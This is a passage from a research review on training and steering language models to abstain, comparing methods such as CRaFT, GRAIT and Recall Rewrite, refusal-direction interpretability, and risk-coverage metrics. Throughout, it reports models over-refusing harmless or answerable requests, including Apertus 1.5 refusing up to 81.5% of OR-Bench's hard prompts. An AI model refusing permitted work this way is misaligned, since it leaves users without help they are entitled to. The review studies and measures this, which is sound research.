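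On MMLU, the score rises from 20.4 points with relabelling by correctness to 34.0 with CRaFT, equivalent to a rise in *J* from about 30 points to 51. CRaFT scores higher than relabelling in all eight comparisons across two models and four datasets. In seven of them, it gives fewer correct answers but scores higher because its wrong answers fall by more. It is therefore misleading to call CRaFT a cure for over-refusal.

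On Natural Questions, both forms of refusal training scored close to zero for Llama 3 8B. Relabelling removed 57% of the original model's correct answers and 57% of its wrong ones, about the same as refusing at random. Telling the original model to say when it did not know worked better, scoring 5.0.

Refusals may not account for the whole drop in correct answers, though. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no refusals in the data, also cut correct answers on Natural Questions from 40.3% to 21.0%. Compared with that model, relabelling lost only 18% of the correct answers and removed 47% of the wrong ones. Much of the apparent over-refusal on this dataset could therefore be knowledge that the model can't use after any kind of fine-tuning.

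The evidence for the rehearsal step is mixed. It raised Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU from 27.2 to 34.0, but Llama 2 7B did slightly better without it on both multiple-choice datasets.

### Weighing each refusal by its side effects

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, choose refusal examples by estimating how training on each one would affect the others. They use gradients. The gradient for an example is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change for its loss to rise fastest, so training moves them the opposite way. If the gradients for two examples point in similar directions, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. The estimated effect is

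influence = *η* × (*g*<sub>1</sub> · *g*<sub>2</sub>)

where *η* is the size of the training step and the dot marks the product of the two gradients.

For each unknown question, GRAIT calculates a score for how closely its gradient matches the average for unknown questions labelled "I don't know". It keeps the questions that match best, since these teach refusal most efficiently. From each one's score, it then subtracts how closely the gradient matches that of known questions, which are given the same label for this calculation. If the result is low, training on the question would make the model refuse known questions almost as much as unknown ones. The question about the Dinder would probably get a low result, because learning to refuse it would also teach the model to refuse the one about the Atbara.

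An example with result *s* has a training weight of e<sup>*s*/*τ*</sup> divided by the average of e<sup>*s*/*τ*</sup> over all the selected refusals. *τ* controls how much the weights differ. For example, with *τ* = 0.5, if the only two selected refusals had results of 0.2 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.62 and 1.38.

Unlike CRaFT, which either keeps or drops each example, this approach can keep a doubtful one and reduce its effect. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods overall on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. However, their derivation assumes that test and training questions come from the same distribution, so it gives no reason to expect good judgement on new subjects, where R-Tuning lost most of its specificity.

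### Prudence and over-conservativeness

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) measures the two effects of refusal training by comparing a model's replies to the same questions before and after it:

- Prudence = questions not answered correctly before and declined now ÷ questions not answered correctly before and either declined or answered wrongly now
- Over-conservativeness = questions answered correctly before and declined now ÷ all questions answered correctly before
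- Honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before training. After training, it answers 45 of those 60 correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines 10. Of the other 40, it answers 6 correctly and 8 wrongly, and declines 26. Over-conservativeness is 10 ÷ 60, or 16.7%, prudence is 26 ÷ 34, or 76.5%, and honesty is 79.9%.

Prudence corresponds to generalisation, and one minus over-conservativeness corresponds to specificity, so the honesty score is 50% plus half of *J*. A model that refuses at random has a *J* of about zero but an honesty score of about 50%, which can make its performance look better.

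SELECT's specificity covers siblings and ancestors of a target concept, whereas over-conservativeness covers every question the model used to answer correctly, however unrelated to the unknown ones. A model could therefore have low over-conservativeness but often refuse questions about closely related concepts, if most of the test is about other things. Prudence excludes questions the model has learned to answer, which is sensible because the model no longer has a reason to decline them.

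Like specificity, over-conservativeness does not penalise a wrong answer. If a model used to know which river the Atbara flows into, its honesty score falls if it now declines the question, but not if it names the wrong river. In a constructed example from Zhu and colleagues' CRaFT paper, two models each get 30% of questions right, but the one that gets 20% wrong has a slightly higher honesty score than the one that gets 15% wrong.

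### Fitting the answers to what the model knows

Refusal training adds refusals for questions the model cannot answer. Another approach removes unknown facts from the training answers, so that fine-tuning never trains the model to state something it has not learned. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this.

UNIT-cut (Wu et al., 2025) splits each training reply into claims and removes those to which the model assigns a low probability in context. FLAME instead replaces the reply with one generated by the base model, on the assumption that its replies will mostly contain facts it has already learned. Becker and colleagues add a step to this approach, called Evidence Rewrite, that checks the base model's claims against Wikipedia.

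Their other method, Recall Rewrite, tests whether the base model knows each claim in a training reply. For the claim that the Atbara flows into the Nile, for example, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, writes five questions that the claim would answer. The base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little remains. So Recall Rewrite also trains the model to refuse, but it changes the answers too.

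Becker and colleagues applied the methods to 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a small open base model, on each version. Recall Rewrite kept 79% of the claims that required knowledge, so the base model could not reliably recall roughly one in five of them, even though this was ordinary instruction data.

Becker and colleagues then asked the models for short biographies of 500 people. After standard fine-tuning, the model refused 4 requests, and Wikipedia supported 36% of its claims. With Recall Rewrite, it refused 252, and the supported share rose to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561. FActScore, a common summary measure, rose from 34 to 76, mainly because it counts each refusal as a fully accurate reply. The researchers warn against interpreting this rise as better writing at equal coverage. A better sign is that the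 refusals mostly concerned people about whom the model with standard fine-tuning had made things up.

UNIT-cut raised the share of supported claims to 45% without increasing refusals, and kept nearly all of the supported claims. FLAME did no better than standard fine-tuning, probably because the base model's replies already contained made-up claims.

### The same refusals, different answers

In the study's most informative experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the answers. They made three training sets, each with 1,777 ordinary replies and 302 refusals. The claims that required knowledge were all known to the base model in one set, half known in another, and all unknown in the third.

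The three models refused 214, 13 and 4 of the 500 biographies. Confident answers containing unknown facts thus almost cancelled the effect of the refusals, even when they made up only half of the claims. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that ordinary instruction data teach models to guess. It also means that developers cannot judge a training set by its number of refusals alone.

The study ran this test on one base model, and replies in the set with no known claims were somewhat shorter. Neither limitation seems likely to explain a difference this large, but the exact numbers may not hold for other models.

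### Precision and recall on UnknownBench

Becker and colleagues also tested the models on UnknownBench, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They report precision and recall (here, the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses). The number of answerable questions a model refuses can be calculated from these two figures. The last two columns of the table come from that calculation and are not in the study.

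| Task and training | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Answerable questions refused (%) | *J* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts, standard | 43.9 | 79.0 | 12 | 32 |
| Invented concepts, Recall Rewrite | 66.3 | 71.4 | 27 | 40 |
| False premises, standard | 56.6 | 83.1 | 12 | 45 |
| False premises, Recall Rewrite | 64.1 | 74.0 | 23 | 42 |
| Altered search questions, standard | 50.7 | 67.7 | 24 | 27 |
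| Altered search questions, Recall Rewrite | 79.1 | 62.6 | 47 | 32 |

Recall Rewrite refuses more unanswerable questions in every task, but also refuses about twice as many answerable ones. On the altered search questions, which replace random nouns in real queries with invented ones, it refuses nearly half of those it should try to answer.

Recall Rewrite has the highest F-measure on all three tasks, as Becker and colleagues point out, but the F-measure can reward a model for refusing more. By *J*, Recall Rewrite is better than standard training on two tasks and slightly worse on false premises. The gains of 5 to 8 points are much smaller than the increase in recall suggests.

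UNIT-cut scored a *J* of 23 points on invented concepts, worse than standard fine-tuning. Removing unknown facts from the answers improved the model's biographies but did not teach it to recognise concepts that do not exist.

### What sets off a refusal

Several results suggest that a trained model's refusals depend on the form of the request as well as on what the model knows. If training had taught the model only to recognise its own ignorance, the form should not matter.

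Changing the prompt can make a model refuse more often without changing what it knows. In the CRaFT experiments, adding an instruction to admit ignorance raised Llama 2 7B's refusals on MMLU from about 2% to 25%. The model lost 20% of its correct answers and 26% of its wrong ones, a difference (*J*) of only 6 points, so most of the abstention was a response to the prompt's wording. On Llama 3 8B, the same kind of instruction removed 25% of the correct answers and 49% of the wrong ones, so the newer model chose its refusals better. A study that compares a trained model with an untrained one should therefore give both the same instruction, or the difference may come from the prompt.

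Permission to refuse does not always have such an effect. When Zhang and colleagues told their untrained models that they could refuse, the models still answered most of the unanswerable questions. A low abstention rate may therefore mean that a model does not follow the instruction, and it is weak evidence about whether the model could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Training can also make a model refuse requests it should answer. On a test of instruction following, Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative writing tasks. Writing a poem rarely requires obscure facts, so the model probably did not refuse because it lacked knowledge. The refusals in its training data came from open-ended requests that had lost most of their content, and the model may have learned to associate requests of that form with refusal.

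### Apertus 1.5 and two kinds of refusal

A commercial or public chat model goes through several training stages after supervised fine-tuning, and these can change how often it refuses far more than training on a few hundred examples does. Becker and colleagues tested the published versions of OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, at each stage. It refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 229 after reinforcement learning. The number of supported claims did not fall, so in this case little accurate information was lost through the refusals.

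Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from a group of Swiss institutions, had a worse result. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) measured refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench, a safety test made up largely of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of them after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% after alignment, the later stages that tune a model to people's preferences and a set of published principles. The 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the rise came with DPO. Some of the requests are reasonable to refuse, so Xu and colleagues treat the increase as a trend and do not count every refusal as an error.

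OR-Bench tests for over-refusal, meaning whether a model declines requests because they look dangerous. A model could refuse every question in the benchmark even if it were able to answer them all, so over-refusal does not measure whether a model says "I don't know" at the right times. To test how models handle missing knowledge, Xu and colleagues compared the finished Apertus 1.5 models with Apertus 1.0 on HalluLens, a separate set of tests.

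| HalluLens result (%) | 1.0 8B | 1.5 8B | 1.0 70B | 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real entities: correct | 18.8 | 15.2 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| Real entities: wrong | 71.9 | 71.5 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Real entities: refused | 9.4 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Invented entities: abstained | 27.0 | 87.1 | 61.5 | 87.9 |

The new 8-billion-parameter model refused about four percentage points more of the short factual questions about real entities than the old one. Its share of correct answers fell by nearly as much, while its share of wrong answers barely changed. The new 70-billion-parameter model refused fewer of these questions and answered more of them wrong. Both models also had further pretraining between versions, so alignment may not be the cause.

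By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 87.1% of invented entities, more than three times the rate of its predecessor. Yet it attempted nearly nine in ten of the questions about real entities and got most of them wrong. One plausible reason is that an unfamiliar name can serve as a cue to abstain. A question about the birthday of a painter whose works the model can name contains no such cue, even if the model never learned the date.

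## What inside the model makes refusal spread

A model may refuse needlessly because it misclassifies a harmless concept as a forbidden one or because it has become too likely to refuse. These refusals look the same in the model's output, so researchers try to tell the causes apart by examining its activations. Their results suggest that recognising a concept and producing a refusal are partly separate processes, and that refusals on different grounds share some internal mechanisms. Both findings could help explain why refusal spreads, although nobody appears to have tested them on a tree of related concepts.

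### How researchers find a direction

At each layer, the activations for one word form a list of numbers, with 2,560 entries in Qwen3-4B, for example. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. If activations tend to lie further along some direction for questions a model should decline than for questions it should answer, that direction helps distinguish the two.

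Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, estimate directions from pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. One pair asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel, and who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. They record the activations at the end of each question and compute

*r* = average over the questions to decline − average over the questions to answer

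Averaging cancels the differences that vary from pair to pair and keeps those that separate the two groups. To steer the model, researchers rescale *r* to length 1, multiply it by *m*, and add it to the activations for a new question. If a positive *m* makes the model abstain more often and a negative *m* makes it abstain less often, the direction affects abstention.

Matching the questions matters because the average keeps every consistent difference between the two groups. If the questions to decline were all blunt commands and the others were all polite, the direction would partly represent politeness. Itai and colleagues found that directions from matched pairs changed abstention more than directions from separately collected questions. However, they tested both kinds of direction on pairs matched in the same way, which gave the matched directions an advantage.

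### Recognising the topic and deciding to refuse

To refuse a question about the Nile under a ban on questions about rivers, a model has to detect that the question falls under the ban, and that detection has to make it more likely to refuse. SELECT's conditional steering builds in these two steps by hand, with one vector for the concept and another for refusal.

An error in recognition affects particular concepts. Generalisation falls when the model doesn't recognise the Nile as a river and so answers questions about it, and specificity falls when the model treats oceans as rivers and so refuses. An error in the decision to refuse affects many concepts at once. When the tendency to refuse is too weak, the model may recognise the Nile as a river and still describe it. When a faint resemblance to rivers is enough to trigger refusal, the model refuses questions about oceans, lakes and water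 bodies.

To abstain on unknown concepts, a model has to recognise whether it has learned about a concept. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this in Gemma 2, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction in activation space.

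They scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown entities on which it was active from the share of known ones, or the reverse. Like *J*, this score is a difference between two rates. To find features that applied to all four types of entity, they took each feature's lowest score across the types and chose the features for which it was highest. These were in the middle layers. One was active on unknown names of all four types, including "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". In these examples, at least, resembling a famous name was not enough to make an entity count as known.

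Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any chat training, and used them to steer the chat model. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and in one example it refused a question about a famous basketball player. This is good evidence that recognition and refusal are separate. The base model already had a signal for unfamiliar names, and chat training appears to have connected it to refusal.

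The unknown-entity feature also affects how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the question. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the feature reduced their attention even to known ones. If the feature activated by mistake for a village the model had learned about, it could therefore prompt a refusal and make facts about that village harder to retrieve.

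Asking the model whether it knows a name is a poor way to read this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the features shifted that answer only slightly.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. As Itai and colleagues summarise it, the model has a circuit that makes it refuse by default, and features for known entities switch that circuit off. When those features activate by mistake, the model invents an answer. Altering the features in experiments caused both needless refusals and hallucinations.

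On this account, a familiar painter's name activates the known-entity features and switches off the default refusal, even if the question is about a birthday the model never learned. This could be why Apertus 1.5 abstained on most invented entities but on few real ones. It might also explain some hallucinations on PhantomBench, whose invented names contain pieces of real ones, but this is a guess.

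In the Anthropic account, a model refuses unless something marks the concept as known, but the clearest effect in Gemma came from a feature that marks an entity as unknown. Strengthening Gemma's known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, less than one would expect if that feature were the main control on refusal. The two models may work differently. The Anthropic evidence is also selective. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their successes as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, but do not claim to know how common it is.

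A model may also register some uncertainty about the missing birthday but answer anyway. Ferrando and colleagues took questions that an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had attempted and looked for features that differed between correct and wrong answers. The best feature, measured just before the answer began, ranked a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random correct one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation".

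None of this explains why a model describes the Nile despite a ban on rivers. The Nile is familiar, so the model's features for known entities make it more likely to answer. A ban can only overcome that tendency through some other sign that the question is about a river.

### Do knowledge and safety refusals share a core?

If different kinds of refusal use the same internal direction, training a model to refuse for one reason could make it refuse for another. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested for a shared direction using 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one example, all four prompts are questions about how to find a phone number. One is about a character in a novel, whose number the model cannot know, and another is about a neighbour, whose number it should not give out. The two controls are about the Library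 of Congress and the building's management office.

They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with a version of each that they had trained on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they subtracted the average activations for the controls from the average for the refused prompts. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to zero. Two newer models, with 9 and 12 billion parameters, gave 0.78 and 0.72.

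Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction midway between them. The projection equals √((1 + *c*) ÷ 2), where *c* is the cosine, so it isn't additional evidence.

The overlap between safety refusals and knowledge refusals was uneven. A probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also separated knowledge refusals from their controls, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared part. The difference could also arise because invented names give the knowledge probe an easy cue that is absent from the safety prompts.

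The parts specific to each kind of refusal became clearest in the last layers. Son and colleagues converted one model's final-layer directions into words. The shared part favoured "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between the two kinds separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They propose that a model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason.

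The design may exaggerate the overlap. The instructions for writing controls recommended public institutions for both kinds of refusal, so both directions could partly represent a change from a private or obscure target to a public one. The topics also included weapons, malware and forged documents. A model may refuse a question about an invented weapon partly because it sounds dangerous, which would make a knowledge refusal resemble a safety refusal. Son and colleagues also kept only sets on which all six models refused both targets and answered both controls, so the sets contain no over-refusals.

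### Training for one refusal changes the other

The training runs from the same study give more direct evidence that refusal spreads. Son and colleagues used CRaFT for knowledge refusals and FalseReject for safety refusals. FalseReject also trains a model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
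|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.4 | 35.3 | 82.8 |
| Knowledge only | 59.6 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Safety only | 12.4 | 20.4 | 79.6 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2 | 18.2 | 32.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8 | 65.8 | 84.2 |

Knowledge training more than doubled Llama's refusals of safe prompts with alarming wording, although those prompts do not test obscure facts. Qwen's refusals rose too. Gemma's fell, but the original Gemma had refused more of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones (78%), so its starting point is hard to interpret.

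Refusal also spread from safety training to factual questions. On TriviaQA, safety training raised Llama's refusal rate from 17% to 32%. Its correct answers fell from 63% to 49% while its wrong answers stayed at about 19%, so it got no better at refusing questions it would have answered wrongly. Gemma lost about a third of both its correct and its wrong answers, much as if it had refused at random. Qwen's extra refusals were more selective, removing 32% of its wrong answers and 13% of its correct ones.

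All three models refused far fewer safe prompts when safety training came last. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppresses answering if it comes first. A simpler explanation is that the last stage has the most influence, and only the safety stage trains the model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Son and colleagues also mixed the two datasets in a single run. For Llama, this kept refusals of safe prompts at 16% but reduced correct TriviaQA answers to 38%, compared with 57% when safety training followed knowledge training.

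Training order hardly affected the accuracy gap between the two probes. For Llama, the gap was 22 points with knowledge training first and 24 with safety training first, yet the first version refused 15% of the safe prompts and the second refused 75%. The gap is therefore a poor indicator of how much a model over-refuses.

### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety

Itai and colleagues used a wider range of questions to look for a shared direction. They used 64 matched pairs for each of three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a concept the model does not know, and a harmful request. The ambiguous questions leave out a detail, such as which of several films called *Casino Royale* the user means. They steered Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B and counted abstentions on 128 new pairs for each reason, with three responses per question.

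In Qwen3-4B, steering in the middle layers changed abstention on all three grounds. Adding a direction also increased abstention on answerable questions, so at least part of the directions' effect is to make the model abstain more in general.

Steering with the missing-knowledge or safety direction changed abstention on all three grounds, while steering with the ambiguity direction changed abstention for missing knowledge but not for safety. In one case, the model had said it did not recall a fictional character in a film. When steered against the safety direction, it named an invented actress for the part.

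Both studies therefore found that knowledge and safety refusals overlap, but the amount of overlap differed. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between the most effective missing-knowledge and safety directions was 0.19, compared with at least 0.70 in the other study. The cosine was 0.16 between the ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions, and 0.09 between the ambiguity and safety directions. With a random direction, the cosine would usually be within about 0.02 of zero, so these overlaps are small but larger than chance would explain.

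The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Itai and colleagues based their missing-knowledge questions on ordinary web searches, whereas Son and colleagues took both kinds of refusal from the same sensitive topics. The studies also used different models, and the cosine of 0.19 is between directions from different layers, while the higher figures are for directions within one layer.

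A small overlap can still matter when the steering is strong. Itai and colleagues steered with *m* = 16 in their main experiment, which moves the activations 16 units along the safety direction and therefore about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction (16 × 0.19). Even small movements along a direction had a noticeable effect. They also describe work by Joad and colleagues (2026), who found distinct directions for different categories of refusal but a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal when steering with any of them.

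### Harmless words that training links to refusal

A shared direction might explain how refusal spreads between grounds, but not why models refuse some harmless questions and not others. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends on the wording of the training examples. For example, training a model to refuse a request for help creating a fake testimonial video may also link refusal to the harmless parts of the request, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". They call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

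GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each training request and kept the rest, then rewrote the results at three levels, each less similar to the original. The table gives the percentage of these harmless requests that two models refused before and after safety training on a mix of refusals and ordinary answers. The Llama 3 model was a version with most of its earlier safety behaviour removed.

| Harmless request | Llama 3: before | Llama 3: after | Llama 2: before | Llama 2: after |
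|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Any details may be dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

After training, the models' refusals changed little when requests were only reworded, but a lot when content was removed. The models therefore seem to have linked refusal more to what the requests were about than to their exact words. Llama 2 already refused the closest requests more often before training, but its refusal rate also rose more for them after training, by 45 points compared with 29 for the most distant requests.

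Xue and colleagues then measured how close other harmless questions came to the triggers in the activations of Llama 2, after training it only on refusals. The questions it refused lay closer to the triggers than those it accepted. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they compared activations in later layers at the end of the question, where the model may already be preparing a refusal. The model refused 95% of the triggers, so the other refused questions could lie near them simply because it was about to refuse both. Measuring the same distances before the safety training would help rule this out.

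Changing the training data provides better evidence. Llama 3 refused 57% of the harmless questions in Koala, a set of dialogue prompts, when its ordinary training examples were about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. It refused 21% when those were replaced with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. With examples built from the two more distant rewrites, it refused 55% and 60%, so similarity to the refused requests mattered a great deal. However, the model trained on the closest examples complied with 8% of harmful requests on one test, compared with 1% for the model trained on Alpaca.

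Refusal triggers could also explain why a model trained to refuse questions about one concept also refuses questions about sibling concepts. If a model is trained to refuse a question about the leading causes of river pollution, it may also learn to refuse questions about pollution in the Atlantic, because everything in the question except the word "river" applies equally to oceans. This would fit the low specificity of supervised fine-tuning in SELECT, where few of the ordinary examples were about concepts closely related to the target. It also resembles the static conflict in refusal-aware tuning, in which "I don't know" spreads from one question to a nearly identical one.

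However, Xue and colleagues studied only safety refusals. Zero-shot prompting also causes over-refusal on sibling concepts, without any training on refusals about the target, so triggers cannot be the whole explanation. One could test the role of triggers in SELECT by comparing two sets of questions about oceans, one that reuses the wording of refused river questions and one that doesn't. If triggers matter, a fine-tuned model should refuse questions in the first set more often.

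### What steering can establish

Steering shows that changing a model's activations can change its response, but the model may not normally produce that response in the same way. The change is often large. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the model's own activation vector in the relevant layers. A change that large could produce refusals by putting the model in a state that ordinary questions never cause.

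As a check, Itai and colleagues steered with random directions of the same size and found no clear change in abstention, so the effect depended on the direction as well as the strength. The evidence is stronger when blocking a direction has the opposite effect from steering with it. When Ferrando and colleagues blocked Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity direction, the model refused far fewer questions about unknown entities. This suggests that the model relies on the direction even without steering, although blocking it could also disrupt other processing.

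In Son and colleagues' experiments, adding refusal directions greatly increased refusals in the trained Llama but had a much smaller effect in Gemma, even though Gemma's two directions also overlapped substantially. High cosine similarity between the directions therefore does not guarantee that adding them will strongly affect behaviour.

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The only commercial model tested was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from 2024. Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters than in one with 2 billion. The mechanisms may differ in the much larger models that companies now deploy.

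None of the experiments compared a target concept with its descendants, siblings and ancestors. A direct test would tell a model to avoid rivers, collect its needless refusals to questions about oceans, and measure both the river direction and the refusal direction on those questions. If the questions strongly activated the river direction, the model would probably be confusing the concepts. If they barely activated it but the model still refused, the more likely cause would be that the model refuses too easily.

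## Refusing more versus telling known from unknown

In many of the results so far, a model that declined more of the questions it should have declined also declined more of the ones it should have answered. This pattern does not by itself show that every gain in generalisation must reduce specificity.

The argument is that a model refuses when some internal signal, such as low confidence, passes a threshold. The signal is imperfect, so it doesn't separate some questions the model could answer from ones it couldn't. Making the model refuse more readily therefore stops more good answers along with more bad ones.

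The threshold is a simplification, but confidence cut-offs and conditional steering do work roughly this way. The signal is also clearly imperfect, at least on hard tests, since the highest *J* in SELECT was 74 points. But the signal can be improved, and the conclusion depends on the rarely stated assumption that it cannot. López-Ávila and colleagues raised *J* by about 25 points by adding harmless political questions to the training data. In SELECT, by contrast, switching prompts made Mistral 7B answer more questions but left *J* almost unchanged.

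Suppose a model gives every question a doubt score and refuses to answer when the score is above a cut-off. The scores for known and unknown questions follow bell curves of the same width, with the average for known questions one standard deviation lower. With the cut-off halfway between the averages, generalisation and specificity are both 69%. Lowering the cut-off by half a standard deviation makes the model refuse more, which raises generalisation to 84% but reduces specificity to 50%. If the model were better at telling known from unknown, so that the averages were two standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between them would give 84% on both.

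The claim is true in a weaker form, because any particular model does face the trade-off once its signal is fixed. Some overlap may also be impossible to remove. If a model that samples its answers gets a question right on six tries out of ten, no signal available beforehand can predict whether the next try will be right.

### Coverage and risk

A tester needs two numbers to distinguish a moved threshold from a better signal: coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Chow, who worked out the best rule for trading errors against rejections in 1970, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who formalised the trade-off between risk and coverage in 2010.

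Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. The table compares several ways of withholding some answers. For generalisation and specificity, a question counts as unknown if the model would get it wrong. All the numbers are made up, and those for random refusal are averages.

| Rule | Answered | Wrong answers left | Risk (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | *J* (points) |
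|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Withhold 30 wrong, 6 right | 64 | 10 | 15.6 | 75 | 90 | 65 |
| Withhold 36 at random | 64 | 25.6 | 40 | 36 | 64 | 0 |
| Withhold 36 wrong, 24 right | 40 | 4 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 50 |

Random refusal leaves the risk at 40% because it removes right and wrong answers in proportion, but it reduces the number of wrong answers from 40 to 25.6. A developer who reported only the number of wrong answers could claim to have prevented more than a third of the model's errors, even though the method refuses at random regardless of what the question was.

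The last row could be the same confidence signal as in the second row with a stricter cut-off. Its risk is lower (10% against 15.6%), but so is its *J*. Some algebra shows how both can happen. Write *r*<sub>0</sub> for the risk when the model answers everything, *c* for coverage and *J* as a fraction. If the system only withholds answers and never changes them, then

risk = *r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>0</sub>) × *J* ÷ *c*

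For the second row, that is 0.4 − 0.24 × 0.65 ÷ 0.64, or 15.6%. Risk falls as *J* rises, but for any *J* above zero it also falls as coverage shrinks. If two systems withhold the same number of answers from the same model, the one with the lower risk must also have the higher *J*.

The risk–coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage as the cut-off moves from lenient to strict. Random refusal produces a flat line at 40%. A better signal produces a lower curve, and the area under it summarises the signal's quality over all cut-offs. Even a perfect signal can't bring the risk to zero at every level of coverage. This model has only 60 right answers, so at 64% coverage at least 4 of its 64 answers must be wrong.

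### Scores that reward refusing

Studies that train models to abstain usually report one score, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* argues that no single score is enough to evaluate abstention. For example, one model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while a second answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower hallucination rate, with wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions compared with 8% for the second. The second has the higher accuracy over all questions, at 72% compared with 4.95%. Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it gave only the 5% of answers in which it was most confident.

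Every such score has to put a value on an abstention. Overall accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and another common score, accuracy minus hallucination rate, puts it halfway between. Scoring only the questions that the model answered avoids this problem but doesn't penalize refusals.

For the benchmark *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (February 2026) asked 25 models to write short overviews of randomly chosen people, businesses, paintings and other subjects, and to include three particular facts in each. A program sorted the replies into abstentions, replies that resembled the subject's Wikipedia description (which they call aligned) and replies that didn't, which counted as hallucinations. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave aligned replies to 38.80% of the questions, but Llama abstained on 31.20% and hallucinated on 30.00%,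 while Gemma abstained on 2.53% and hallucinated on 58.67%.

Robertson and colleagues take the equal alignment rates as a sign that the two models know about the same amount. That may be wrong, because Llama could have declined some questions it was able to answer. If Gemma had declined questions at random until it answered as few as Llama, only about 27% of its replies would have been aligned, which is lower than Llama's rate. So Llama either chose its refusals better than chance or knew more than Gemma, but we can't tell which from the published figures.

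The benchmark's headline score is also hard to interpret because it combines points for facts with points for abstaining. A reply can earn three points for its facts, and an abstention always earns one, so a model that declined every question would score 33% before an adjustment for question difficulty. Six of the 25 models scored less than that, including Llama (28.9%) and Gemma (19.5%). The published rates imply that these two models earned almost the same from facts, about 18 and 19 percentage points, so Llama's lead comes from its points for abstaining.

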